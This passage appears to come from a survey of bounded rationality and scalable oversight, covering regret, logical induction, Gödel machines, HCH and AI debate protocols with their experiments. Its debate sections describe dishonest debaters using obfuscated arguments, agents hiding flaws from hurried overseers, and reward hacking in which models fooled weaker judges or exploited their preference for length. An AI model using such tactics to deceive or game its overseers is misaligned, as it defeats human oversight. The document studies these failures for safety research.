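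An experimenter can run this test without finding beliefs or desires inside the machine. But she has to know the best use of the agent's resources, which restricts her to small tasks. It is also doubtful that passing the test is enough, since a chess program might adapt perfectly to a faster clock and still have no way to process a complaint about its last move.

This kind of accountability requires a standard by which the action was a mistake. Under indirection, the traveler could answer any complaint about her hotel by saying that she had searched appropriately, and she would have nothing to correct. Level separation lets her defend her search and still change the booking.

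## Regret and unexploitability: comparing the agent with cheap rivals

An overseer can show that an agent made a mistake without knowing the best choice, by showing that a rival, meaning another way of deciding, does better. Fan and colleagues did this with an equal split of the token budget as the rival. They found that language models scored higher on long exams with the equal split than when the models divided the budget themselves.

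Several standards build on this comparison. An agent meets them if no rival in a given class, usually programs that need little computation, could keep outperforming it. These standards don't require anyone to work out whether any particular computation was worth running.

### Regret

Regret is the amount by which the best rival in a class would have outscored the agent. Suppose the agent makes $T$ decisions, each worth between 0 and 1. If it earns $r_t$ in round $t$, and rival $i$ would have earned $r_{i,t}$, its regret is

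$$R_T = \max_i \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_{i,t} \;-\; \sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t .$$

A simple method keeps regret low. The agent gives every rival a weight and in each round follows one at random, with probabilities proportional to the weights. It then reduces the weights of the rivals that would have done badly. If there are $N$ rivals and the agent reduces the weights at the right rate, its expected regret is at most

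$$\sqrt{\tfrac{T}{2}\ln N},$$

provided the rewards don't depend on the agent's random draw in the same round. With 10 rivals and 10,000 rounds, the limit is 107, or about 0.01 per round. It grows more slowly than the number of rounds, so the average regret shrinks toward zero. With a million rivals the limit rises only to 263, but the agent then has to work out in every round what a million rivals would have earned. Orton (2023), in *Computationally Bounded Rationality From Three Perspectives*, studies this exchange for an agent that can run a limited number of solvers on each problem. Running more of them gives a stronger guarantee.

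The agent does not check whether its rule for changing the weights is the best one, because the bound already holds for that rule. Anyone with a better way of choosing among the rivals can add it to the class as another rival. An overseer can check the result by running the rivals on the logged problems and adding up their scores. This works for delivery routes but not for conversations with customers, because nobody knows how a customer would have answered a different message.

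### Beliefs that no cheap trader can exploit

*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) applies the idea to beliefs about mathematics. Every day, a reasoner sets a price between $0 and $1 for each statement in a formal language and has to buy and sell shares at those prices. A share pays $1 if the statement is true, so a price of 75 cents represents 75 percent confidence. Meanwhile, a slow theorem prover adds to a list of proved statements.

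The rivals are traders, programs that read the past and current prices and place orders. A trader is efficiently computable if its running time on day $n$ is at most polynomial in $n$. A trader exploits the reasoner if its possible losses are bounded but its possible gains are not. For example, suppose the reasoner prices "1 + 1 = 2" at 50 cents forever, and a trader buys one share a day. If the proof arrives on day 10, the trader never has more than $5 at risk, and from then on it gains 50 cents a day. A reasoner that no efficiently computable trader can exploit is called a logical inductor.

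Garrabrant and colleagues prove that a computer program can meet this criterion for any theorem prover. They also prove that a logical inductor's prices eventually settle and that the final prices obey the laws of probability. If the distant digits of π are hard to predict, the price of "the $n$th digit of π is a 7" approaches 10 cents as $n$ grows. Savage's bettor needed a probability like this, which Savage's theory couldn't provide. A logical inductor also learns to give high prices to theorems that follow an easily computed pattern, often long before the prover reaches them.

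Their algorithm combines a growing list of traders into one large trader, giving each a budget and later ones less weight. It then looks for prices at which the large trader can gain almost nothing. Such prices exist because traders must adjust their orders continuously as prices change, so between a price at which a trader buys and one at which it sells, there is a price at which it does neither. Without this rule, the statement "today's price of this statement is below 50 cents" would have no stable price, since traders could buy it at any price below 50 cents and sell it at 50 cents or above.

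The regress stops because the algorithm doesn't need a higher-level method for judging traders. A program that searches for flaws in the prices is one more trader, and so is one that searches for flaws the first program missed. Both are already in the class if they are efficiently computable.

This takes an enormous amount of computation. Garrabrant and colleagues call the running time "abysmal", and they prove that no program can calculate how long the reasoner will take to become confident of each provable statement, because such a program could be used to determine which statements are provable, and no program can do that in general. The algorithm also can't concentrate on the statements that matter for a decision, so it doesn't solve the problem of allocating computation. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) adds that the theory gives no useful estimate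 of how much computation a task requires.

To check the criterion, an overseer would need a proof about the program, because any finite record of prices is compatible with both meeting and violating the criterion. A trader's winnings so far, whether zero or a million dollars, don't show whether it will win more later.

### Testing whatever promises more

A logical inductor has beliefs but doesn't make decisions. *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) defines a related standard for choices. In each round, the agent picks one of several options, estimates its reward, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. Its rivals are hypotheses that each recommend an option and promise a reward. An agent that meets the standard's two conditions is called a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA).

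1. It doesn't overestimate. If $e_t$ is its estimate and $r_t$ its reward, the average of $e_t - r_t$ is at most zero in the limit.
2. It covers every hypothesis in the class. If a hypothesis promises more than the agent's estimate in infinitely many rounds, the agent must have a reason to reject it. The agent tests the hypothesis by following its recommendations, and the total of reward minus promise on these tests must fall without limit.

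Suppose that in every round the agent chooses between a sure amount $x$, which varies, and the value of a distant binary digit of π. The hypothesis "take the sure amount, and expect $x$" always keeps its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often, and its estimate must eventually stay at or above $x$. The hypothesis "take the digit, and expect 0.49" does slightly better than it promises, so the estimate must also eventually stay at or above 0.49. The same holds for every promise below 0.5. Since the agent can't overestimate, it has to earn what it estimates. If it can't predict the digits, then in nearly all rounds it must take the digit when $x$ is below 0.5 and the sure amount when $x$ is above 0.5.

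Oesterheld and colleagues construct such an agent with an auction. Each hypothesis has an account and bids the reward it promises, up to its balance. The highest bidder determines the agent's choice, pays its bid and receives the reward. Every hypothesis also gets an allowance, such as $1/(n i^2)$ for hypothesis $i$ in round $n$. The total allowance per round shrinks toward zero, but each hypothesis's allowances add up without limit over time, so even a bankrupt one can eventually bid again.

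If every hypothesis runs within a time proportional to $g(t)$, the agent needs time proportional to $g(t)q(t)$, where $q$ must grow without limit but can do so arbitrarily slowly. Except in trivial cases, an agent can't cover all of these hypotheses within time $g(t)$. If it could, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise the maximum reward. The agent would never follow that recommendation, so it could never test the hypothesis. An agent that meets the standard therefore uses more computation than its rivals.

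Oesterheld and colleagues reject low regret as a requirement, although it would seem simpler, because of cases like this one. Option A pays 0.5. Option B pays 1 if the agent's program chooses A in that round, and otherwise 0. The table shows the averages per round for three agents that don't use random numbers.

| What the agent does | It earns | "Always A" would earn | "Always B" would earn | Regret |
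|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always takes A | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| Alternates between A and B | 0.25 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| Always takes B | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |

An agent that alternates between A and B has half the regret of one that always takes A, but it also earns half as much. The agent that always takes A has regret only because of a payment of 1 that it could never collect. A BRIA tests B now and then, gets 0 each time, and takes A in nearly all rounds. An agent with a private source of random numbers could achieve low regret, but Oesterheld and colleagues find it implausible that rationality should require randomizing. They seem right, at least for cases like this one.

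A hypothesis can use any method of deciding, including a method for choosing other methods. The agent judges every hypothesis by whether following it earns the reward it predicts, so it needs no separate standard for each level of metareasoning. But this standard constrains behavior only in the long run. Oesterheld and colleagues think that a theory of how best to use, say, ten hours of computing on any given problem "cannot exist".

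### Justifying the part that never changes

Each of these agents has a fixed part, such as the rule for changing weights or the auction, and one can still ask what justifies it. In reply to a blog post about this regress, Vanessa Kosoy, who works on the mathematical theory of AI alignment, proposed that the justification should be a regret bound.

In her design, a small core program learns by trial and error and is connected to a computer on which it can run other programs. The core treats this computer as part of its environment, so it learns which programs are worth running the same way it learns anything else. It learns partial models of the world, each of which describes some pattern and leaves the rest open. It doesn't need a complete model, which wouldn't fit in its memory. The bound would guarantee that the agent does nearly as well as possible at exploiting the patterns that hold.

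The theorem adds no further level of deliberation because the agent doesn't have to use it. The designer proves it once, and an overseer can check the proof. But it justifies the core only for a particular class of models, and someone could always ask for a core with a better bound. Kosoy's proposal requires only a provably good core, not the best one, which I. J. Good's type II rationality would require.

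The proposal is still a research program, not an algorithm with a known running time. Kosoy (2023) wrote in *The Learning Theoretic Agenda Status 2023* that most of the work lay ahead, and later added that there were still more open problems than researchers to work on them. The existing bounds depend heavily on their assumptions. *Dimensional regret without resets* describes an earlier bound that is proportional to $\sqrt{1-\gamma}$ if the environment restarts regularly and to $\sqrt[3]{1-\gamma}$ if it never does, where $\gamma$ is the weight of a reward one step later relative to a reward now. For a patient agent with $1-\gamma$ equal to one in a million, these factors are 0.001 and 0.01.

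### Universal search

In some older constructions, the program itself searches for better methods. Leonid Levin's universal search handles problems whose answers are quick to check, such as factoring a large number. It runs all possible programs in parallel, gives a program of $l$ bits a fraction $2^{-l}$ of the time, and checks every answer. If some program of $l$ bits can find an answer and have it checked in time $t$, universal search finds one within time $2^l \cdot t$.

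The factor $2^l$ doesn't depend on the size of the problem, so theorists call the search optimal up to a constant factor. For a program of 20 bits, the constant is about a million, so one second of running time becomes 12 days of search. For 40 bits, it becomes 35,000 years, and most useful programs are far longer.

Hutter (2002), in *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems*, reduced the factor to 5. His algorithm starts with any correct method for the problem. It uses 10 percent of its time to list proofs, looking for programs that provably give the same answers within a provable time limit. Another 10 percent goes to calculating those time limits for the input at hand. With the remaining 80 percent, it runs the program with the lowest limit found so far for 1 step, then 2, 4, 8 and so on, until one finishes. For every program $p$ with such proofs and a time limit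 $t_p(x)$ on input $x$, the total time is at most

$$5\,t_p(x) + d_p \cdot \mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x) + c_p,$$

where $\mathrm{time}_{t_p}(x)$ is the time needed to calculate the limit. The constants $d_p$ and $c_p$ don't depend on the input.

Hutter's example is multiplying two $n$-by-$n$ matrices. The standard method takes about $2n^3$ operations, and he cites another that takes only on the order of $n^{2.81}$. If the axioms are strong enough to prove the second method correct and fast, Hutter's algorithm can start from the standard method and still come within a factor of about 5 of the faster one on large enough matrices. The same holds for any other method with such proofs, even one nobody has discovered yet.

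But nobody could use the algorithm in practice, because the constant $c_p$ is too large. Hutter calls the bounds on the constants "tremendous". $c_p$ is roughly $40 \cdot 2^{l+1}$ multiplied by the time needed to check a proof of $l$ bits, which is more than $10^{302}$ steps even for a proof of 1,000 bits (about 125 characters).

The algorithm doesn't evaluate whether 20 percent is the right share of computation to use in looking for better programs. A smaller share would bring the factor of 5 closer to 4 but increase the constants. The algorithm also avoids Blum's result that some problems have no fastest program, because it is compared only with programs that have proofs of correctness and speed. As with asymptotic bounded optimality, an overseer can't use the guarantee to tell whether an agent is wasting computation on problems of realistic size.

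### Rewriting the program after a proof

Hutter's division of time is fixed, however bad it turns out to be. Schmidhuber (2003), in *Gödel Machines*, describes a program that can change every part of its own code. He named it after the logician Kurt Gödel, who showed how formal statements can refer to themselves. It starts with an ordinary problem-solving program, a proof searcher, and axioms that describe the hardware, the initial code, the environment and the utility function, including the cost of computation. The searcher looks for a proof that

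$$u(\text{switch to the new code now}) > u(\text{keep the current code and go on searching}).$$

Once it finds one, the machine runs the new code, which may replace anything, including the proof searcher.

The right-hand side of the inequality covers every rewrite that the current searcher might find later. If waiting for a better one were worthwhile, the inequality would be false, and the machine couldn't prove it as long as the axioms are true. Schmidhuber concludes that each rewrite is globally optimal, given the axioms and the initial searcher. The proof also accounts for how a rewrite affects the way the machine will make later ones. He describes the meta levels as "collapsed into one".

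The initial search is again very slow. It resembles universal search, except that it runs programs that write proofs. With a set of 16 instructions, there are about a trillion such programs that are 10 instructions long. The machine may be able to speed up its own searcher early on, since it may be easy to prove that doubling a subroutine's speed is worth the brief interruption.

But a machine can meet this standard while keeping its initial program forever, however bad it is, if it never finds a proof that a rewrite would help. Gödel's incompleteness theorem implies that some true statements have no proof, and these may include the statement that a particular rewrite would help. Schmidhuber replies that humans couldn't do much in such cases either, but test results can give programmers good reason to adopt a change without a proof.

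Requiring proofs helps the overseer because checking a proof takes far less time than finding it, so she can verify that the machine never rewrote itself without one. She still has to decide whether the axioms describe the real environment, since a false axiom could lead the machine to prove that a harmful change is useful.

### Decisions that happen only once

Suppose an agent has to decide once whether to shut down a damaged power plant. With 10 rivals and one round, the regret bound is $\sqrt{0.5 \ln 10}$, or about 1.07. Regret in one round can't exceed 1, so the bound doesn't rule out either choice. A BRIA can also make either choice, because one round doesn't affect a long-run average. Similarly, a logical inductor could have random prices for its first thousand days and still meet its criterion.

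One reply is that the agent can practice if it can simulate the plant. It then gets many tries before the real one, so a guarantee about many rounds becomes relevant. This works only if the simulation resembles the plant closely enough, and the guarantee doesn't ensure that it does.

The Gödel machine is an exception, because its utility function covers its whole lifetime and its axioms can describe a single decision. But until the machine finds its first proof, its initial program makes the decisions, possibly including the one about the plant.

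### Traps

A trap is a mistake that no later action can undo. Suppose in each round an agent can stay where it is and earn 0.6, or go through a door that locks behind it. Beyond the door it will earn either 1 every round or nothing, and it can only find out which by going through.

Over 10,000 rounds, an agent that stays has a regret of 4,000 if the door is good, and an agent that goes through at once has a regret of 6,000 if the door is bad. An agent that goes through at the start with 40 percent probability has an expected regret of 2,400 in either case, and no policy has a lower worst-case expected regret. *Performance guarantees in classical learning theory and infra-Bayesianism* defines a good policy as one with low regret in every environment of a class. No policy meets this standard if the class contains both versions of the door.

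Worse, the BRIA conditions require the agent to go through the door eventually, even if doing so is almost certainly bad. The hypothesis "go through, and expect 1" predicts a higher reward than an agent that stays can truthfully estimate. An agent that stayed forever would reject the hypothesis infinitely often without testing it, which violates the second condition.

Theorists often assume that there are no traps, as *Dimensional regret without resets* does. Kosoy lists traps among the open problems. When traps are possible, finding the policy with the highest expected reward is intractable even with only a few simple possible environments, and it isn't clear what successful learning would mean. A reader of her overview replied that people learn about dangers through safer experiments, such as poking an unknown object with a stick. That helps when a safer experiment is available, but there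 isn't one for the door.

Another remedy is to compare the agent with mentors. The agent consults a mentor less and less often as it learns, and hands over control whenever its own prospects look poor. Theorists have proved that such an agent can keep its regret low relative to its best mentor. If the mentors never go through the door, the agent can stay outside without regret, even if the door was good. This standard is attainable again, but how good it is depends on how well the mentors recognize traps.

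### Rivals too weak to matter

Suppose option A gives a reward of 1 on even days and 0 on odd days, and option B does the reverse. If the only rivals are "always A" and "always B", each averages 0.5 per day. An agent that chooses at random also averages 0.5, so it has no regret on average against these rivals, although a program that alternates would average 1. Adding that program to the rivals would raise the agent's average regret to 0.5 per day, but only someone who has thought of alternating would add it.

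Garrabrant and colleagues include every efficiently computable trader, so their set of rivals isn't limited to those someone thought of. Their criterion also works with smaller classes, such as traders with stricter time limits, which would give what they call "dumber" inductors with better running times. But some programs that meet a stricter limit are still too slow to use in practice, because the limit allows any constant factor.

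An overseer could compare a working agent with a few rivals, such as its previous version, the same agent with a fixed time limit, and one that splits its budget equally. If she can run them all on the same tasks, she can measure the agent's regret against each. Designers can often keep this regret low by having the agent copy whichever rival has done best so far. This comparison would have identified the language models that did worse than an equal split in long exams, but it wouldn't have shown how much better than an equal split they could have done.

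## Oversight targets: what an overseer would approve

An overseer needs a score for every decision to measure an agent's regret. The rules of chess provide one, but when an agent drafts a contract or plans a research project, the only available score may be someone's opinion of the result. An oversight target is the real or idealized verdict that the agent's behavior should match.

### Three verdicts on one contract

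Suppose an agent drafts a 100-page contract and a lawyer oversees its work. She might skim the draft for ten minutes and approve it. After three hours, she might notice that two clauses conflict and reject it. If she could think forever with perfect concentration, she might realize that a court would read the clauses in a way that removes the conflict, and approve the draft again. A designer could make any of these verdicts the agent's target.

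The ten-minute verdict is easy to check because the lawyer actually gives it. But the verdict may be wrong, and an agent that aims for a favorable one does equally well by writing a sound contract or by hiding a bad clause on page 80.

Nobody can check what the lawyer would conclude after endless reflection. Her conclusion may not be well defined, since her opinion might never settle, or might depend on which clause she thought about first. Reflection could also change her values. The AI researcher Paul Christiano worries that someone who thought for a very long time might come to care less about the real world, or become convinced that they live in a simulation.

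The three-hour verdict is a compromise. It is defined fairly precisely, as what she would say after three hours at her desk under normal conditions, and she can check it on a sample. If the agent drafts 1,000 contracts a month, reviewing them all would take her 3,000 hours, but she can review ten chosen at random in 30 hours.

Someone still has to decide that the lawyer will read for three hours. Suppose the errors in a draft would cost $1,000 on average, each hour of reading catches half of the remaining errors, and the lawyer's time costs $100 an hour. The first three hours save $500, $250 and $125, and the fourth would save only $62.50, so she should stop after three. But this calculation requires her to know how quickly she finds errors, and learning that takes more reading at $100 an hour. The overseer therefore faces the same metareasoning regress as the agent. She can end it as an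 agent would, by fixing a reading time in advance without proof that it is the best one.

### Approval-directed agents

In 2014 Christiano proposed what he calls approval-directed agents. In his example, an agent called Arthur estimates how highly its overseer, Hugh, would rate each possible action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. A goal-directed agent instead takes whatever action best serves some goal.

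A goal-directed chess program will play a strong move even if Hugh would consider it a blunder. Arthur will play it only if Hugh would come to see its merits, so the weaker of the two limits the quality of play. But Christiano expects mistakes in Arthur's design to do less harm. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur will act carelessly, whereas an agent with the wrong goal has a reason to hide the problem.

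Hugh's ratings have to reflect how much better one action is than another. Suppose Arthur can drive across a bridge that has a 1 percent chance of collapsing, or take a slightly longer road. Arthur believes Hugh knows whether the bridge is sound. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and every other action a 0, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99 and the detour 0.01, so Arthur crosses. If Hugh instead gives the detour 0.999 when the bridge is sound, the detour's expected rating rises to about 0.999, and Arthur takes the longer road.

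Arthur also has to decide which computations to run when it predicts Hugh's ratings. Christiano suggests that Arthur could base these choices on Hugh's approval too, but only down to a certain level, because predicting approval takes computation. At the lowest level, the program executes an instruction because it comes next in the code, which ends the regress, as Icard's automatic check does.

Actions that Hugh would rate highly by mistake are harder to deal with. The more options Arthur searches, the more likely it is to find one whose description misleads Hugh. Christiano therefore wants the overseer to be smarter than the process that proposes the actions, which means overseers have to improve along with their agents.

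### A human who consults copies of himself

Christiano describes such an overseer in *Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), first published in 2016. Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would if he had the machine. He can therefore consult a copy of himself, who can consult further copies, and so on. Christiano called this arrangement HCH, short for "Humans Consulting HCH", and thought it was the best way so far to specify "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely.

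Let $H(q, A)$ be Hugh's answer to question $q$ when he can consult machine $A$. HCH is then a machine that satisfies

$$A(q) = H(q, A) \quad\text{for every question } q.$$

One can try to reach a fixed point step by step. Let $A_0$ give the answers Hugh would give without a machine, and let $A_{n+1}(q) = H(q, A_n)$. Suppose Hugh can add only two numbers at a time and has a list of 1,000. He splits the list in half, asks the machine for the total of each half, and adds the two totals. $A_0$ can handle two numbers, $A_1$ four, and $A_9$ up to 1,024. From $A_9$ on, every machine gives the same correct total, so the iteration has reached a fixed point for this question.

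This works because Hugh only passes on questions smaller than the one he received. If he passes a question on unchanged, the equation becomes $A(q) = A(q)$, and any answer satisfies it. If he always gives the opposite of the machine's answer, no answer satisfies it, and the iteration alternates between yes and no forever. A reader of the post suggested a worse case, a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into repeating it. Christiano conceded that HCH isn't uniquely defined when questions can lead back to themselves, and that ruling out the bad solutions would take work.

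Lipman's construction also leads to a fixed point, but each level keeps all the options from the levels below, so options are only ever added, until none is missing. Hugh's answers can change completely from one level to the next, so adding levels may not bring them any closer to a final answer.

A designer can make the target definite by limiting the number of levels and the time each copy has to think, but then has to choose both limits. Christiano was asked about a tree with ten levels, in which each person has one day and can ask ten questions. He guessed that this might be enough to get from no calculus to general relativity, and added that most people were less optimistic. The tree would take about 1.1 billion days of work, or three million years, so no overseer could check an agent against it directly. Christiano also defined versions that engineers could build. In one, an algorithm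 predicts what Hugh would say after he consulted the algorithm's own predictions. This system can't be more capable than the algorithm, and Christiano didn't know whether it would continue to reflect Hugh's judgment.

### Asking for a slow definition

A target that takes too long to compute may still be useful. One researcher's overview of work at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) describes a plan to estimate from a model's internal structure how often it will behave unacceptably, without waiting for examples of such behavior. The plan requires "something to align to", a mathematically well-defined function that scores the model's outputs or states of the world, though this function may be slow and impractical.

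Nobody has supplied this function yet. The overview favors having the agent defer to the user's future self on questions the current self can't answer. The agent would then have to make the world better in the user's later judgment without influencing that judgment in its own favor. The researcher calls this the most neglected part of ARC's agenda.

Even with a perfect definition, an agent would have to approximate the function. If the score is defined as the result of a thousand years of deliberation, the definition doesn't settle what counts as a valid approximation, and it is hard to see how to settle that without some other account of what the agent should aim for.

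One reply is that the agent can treat the score as unknown and take the action with the highest expected score, without having to predict the result. Suppose the deliberation would score releasing a new drug at either 10 or −50, and waiting at 3. An agent that considers the good result 90 percent likely expects a score of 4 from the release, so it releases the drug. An agent that considers it 80 percent likely expects −2, so it waits. Both follow the rule, and the function doesn't determine which probability is reasonable. A logical inductor's probabilities would eventually become reasonable, but there is no useful limit on how long that would take.

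### Finding a factor and checking it

An overseer who can't work out a verdict may still be able to check one if somebody gives her the right evidence. For example, to show that 1,022,117 is not prime, she could divide it by each prime in order, which takes 169 divisions to reach the first factor, 1,009. If somebody tells her that 1,022,117 = 1,009 × 1,013, she needs only one multiplication. The factor is a witness, a piece of evidence that makes a claim quick to check. A computer can multiply two random 300-digit primes in a fraction of a second, but no known algorithm finds the factors of their product in polynomial time.

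The claim that a number has *no* factor below 1,000 lacks such a simple witness. To check it directly, the overseer would have to try all 168 primes in that range. But a single factor would refute the claim, so she can ask a second agent to look for one. If the second agent finds none, this supports the claim only to the extent that the agent would have found a factor if there were one.

### Debate with unlimited debaters

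Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) built a training method on this idea in *AI safety via debate*. Two agents answer a question and then take turns making short statements, and a human judge decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. The agents train by playing against each other. The method depends on whether, in this game, "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say one has to test this in each setting.

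To show what a limited judge could achieve, they replace the human with an algorithm $H$ that runs in polynomial time. A judge who works alone can decide the problems in the class P, those that a computer can solve in polynomial time. If one agent supplies a witness, the judge can decide the problems in NP. If a second agent may object to the witness, the first may answer the objection, and so on for a polynomial number of turns, the right answer is "yes" exactly when

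$$\exists x_0\,\forall x_1\,\exists x_2 \cdots\; H(q, x_0, x_1, x_2, \dots) = 1.$$

Here $x_0$, $x_1$ and so on are the agents' statements. Such formulas cover every problem in PSPACE, including many that seem far too hard for the judge.

Suppose, for example, that Alice claims there are 169 primes below 1,000, when there are 168. She then has to say how many are below 500 and how many are above. The true counts are 95 and 73, so at least one of her numbers is wrong, and her opponent, Bob, picks a half she has miscounted. They keep splitting the range this way, and after about ten rounds they disagree about a single number. The judge only has to check whether that number is prime.

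For this to work, Bob has to know which half contains the error. If the numbers have up to 200 binary digits, the best method that Irving and colleagues cite for counting the primes takes on the order of $2^{100}$ steps. Their result assumes that the agents, unlike the judge, have unlimited computing power.

Under the same assumption, the judge needs to read very little of the debate. In *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026), Alice writes down the output of every logic gate in a circuit, and Bob points to one he says is wrong. For a circuit of about a million gates, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which gate Bob means and three more to check it.

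### When the honest side has limits too

Real agents can't do $2^{100}$ steps of work, and a dishonest debater can exploit this. Suppose Alice claims that a product of two large primes is itself prime. She divides the possible factors into ten intervals and claims that none of them contains a factor. Both agents can quickly test that the number isn't prime, so Bob knows that one of the ten claims is false, but neither he nor Alice can find out which. He has to guess, and he will probably pick an interval that contains no factor and lose the debate. Researchers call this an obfuscated argument, and such arguments also arose in earlier experiments without anyone planning them.

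*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) closes this loophole by requiring Alice to write out her whole argument in steps a person could judge. Bob can then examine every step and point to a bad one. The honest agent needs only polynomial time, even against a liar with unlimited computing power, and the number of human judgments stays constant however long the argument is. Alice can't use her ten intervals, because a full argument would have to deal with every possible factor separately.

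In the contract example, the agent would write a justification for each sentence, its opponent would attack one justification, and the lawyer would read only that one. She might then check in ten minutes whether she would approve the draft after three hours of review, or even three years. Both agents need to predict how she would rule on each step. The agent also has to be able to write out all the reasoning, which rules out problems it can solve only by methods it can't put into words.

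*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) describes a later protocol that doesn't need the full argument. Alice again splits her claim into smaller ones, but Bob only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. Alice then picks one for further debate and says whether Bob's probability is too high or too low. Her reward depends on how far off he was. With the ten intervals, Bob can give each claim a probability of 90 percent. Alice can't find the false one any better than he can, so she will usually pick a true one, where he is off by only 10 percentage points. If she splits that claim in the same way, he will be off by about 1 point in the next round, so she earns almost nothing from her lie.

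Bob could use the same tactic against an honest Alice by casting a little doubt on everything. To win, she needs a stable argument, one in which small doubts about the parts cause only small doubts about the conclusion. If the conclusion requires all ten parts of an argument to be true, a 1 percent doubt about each can add up to a 10 percent doubt about the conclusion. If it requires only that a majority of studies support a drug, and two thirds do, the same doubts add up to at most 4 percent. Alice may be unable to find a stable argument for some true claims, and the protocol rejects those claims.

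The honest Bob may need much more computing power than Alice. The guaranteed limit on his work, measured in calls to Alice's own strategy, contains the factor $q \cdot 2^{3q}$, where $q$ is the number of parts. This is 128 for two parts and more than ten billion for ten. Bob could handle the ten intervals easily only because they all looked alike. The first version of the main theorem contained an error in the definition of stability. Three researchers found the error and corrected it for a 2026 revision.

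*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) makes Bob's task easier. Suppose Alice says that a claim is true if most papers in a field support it, and that two thirds of them do. If the claim is false, she must have lied about at least a sixth of all the papers. Bob can then pick one of her supporting papers at random and have at least a one in four chance of catching a lie, without knowing in advance which papers she lied about. If she instead says that 50 of 99 papers support the claim, a lie about just one of them is enough to overturn it, and Bob might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the protocol, Alice loses if Bob objects that such an argument is too sensitive.

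The support for each paper may itself rest on other papers. If a measure of sensitivity $\rho$ is at most 4 at every level and there are $d$ levels, one run of the debate catches a lie with probability at least

$$\frac{1}{\rho^{d}}.$$

With three levels, one run has a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie, so about 190 runs catch one with 95 percent probability. With 99 papers at each step, a judge who checked everything would make 970,299 judgments. Li and colleagues prove that no protocol can do better by more than a constant factor if it can only ask human judges questions and can't inspect their reasoning.

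| Protocol | What the honest side has to do | What it requires of the argument |
|---|---|---|
| Debate (2018) | Find the false part, however much computation that takes | Nothing further |
| Doubly efficient debate (2023) | A polynomial amount of work | Alice writes it out in full |
| Prover-estimator debate (2025) | Alice answers every part; Bob estimates probabilities, with a multiple of Alice's computation | It is stable |
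| Random sampling (2026) | Alice answers every part; Bob calculates how sensitive the argument is and picks a part at random | It is stable |

In *How to Avoid Debate*, Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026) doubt that the two agents will have equal abilities or that one of them will be truthful. They have the judge question only one agent instead. Their method works if the result still holds when a small fraction of the human judgments are wrong, or if the judgments follow a simple algebraic pattern. They cite a proof that no method with one agent works for every computation, because when a result depends on every judgment, the judge has to check them all.

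### Experiments with real judges

In these models, the judge's answer to the last small question counts as the truth. Real judges make mistakes even on small questions, and experiments can measure how many.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people on little-known topics in science and technology. In the basic version, each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Each copy had three turns of up to 100 words. About half the participants started with a false belief about the general topic. In a "consultancy" version, other people questioned a single model that argued for one of the statements, true or false. The researchers also tested language models as judges.

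| Judge | What the judge saw | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person | Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| One person | Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Group of people, votes weighted by confidence | Debate | 45.8% | 65.3% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B | Debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The drop for Claude Sonnet 4 could be due to chance, but the one for Gemma-3-4B is statistically significant. Debate clearly helped people, although the consultancy group started out 10 points higher, which makes the difference in improvement look larger than the 9-point difference in final accuracy. A verdict that is right 58 percent of the time is weak evidence about any one answer, since guessing would be right half the time. An overseer could keep only the verdicts in which the judge was at least 85 percent confident, which were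 right 75 percent of the time but made up just 28 percent of the total.

Whether a debate helps also depends on which model criticizes which. In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a weaker model judged whether a stronger model had solved a programming problem or a logic puzzle. In one version the stronger model defended its answer alone, and in the other a critic could agree or disagree. The critic improved the judge's score, which gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, by 14 to 16 points in three of five pairings of models. It made no real difference in the other two, where the critic was no better than the judge at recognizing wrong answers and the judge tended to summarize the critic's opinion without testing it. Further rounds of argument after the first critique brought no measurable improvement.

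As in the factor example, a critic who finds a test case on which a program fails gives the judge a witness, but the judge benefits only by running the test. Elasky and colleagues suggest checking in advance whether the critic outperforms the judge and whether the judge verifies what the critic says. The first check requires tasks with known answers.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used a weaker judge to train a stronger model on math problems. Without a critic, the model learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted, an example of reward hacking. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6 percent. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7 percent and stayed high for much longer. Training on the true answers reached 77.3 percent, so adding the critic closed about 45 percent of the gap between training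 without a critic and training on the true answers.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs it wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge favored length. Kenton and colleagues stopped this with limits of up to 150 words, which also keep the critic from explaining subtle errors. They think debate training probably leads to hacking the judge unless designers restrict the players. They could measure the judge's mistakes because every problem had a known answer. A company that trains an agent to draft contracts has no answer key, so it would have to compare the judge's verdicts with those of lawyers who had spent much longer on a sample of the drafts.

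## Corrigibility criteria for agents that cannot compute everything

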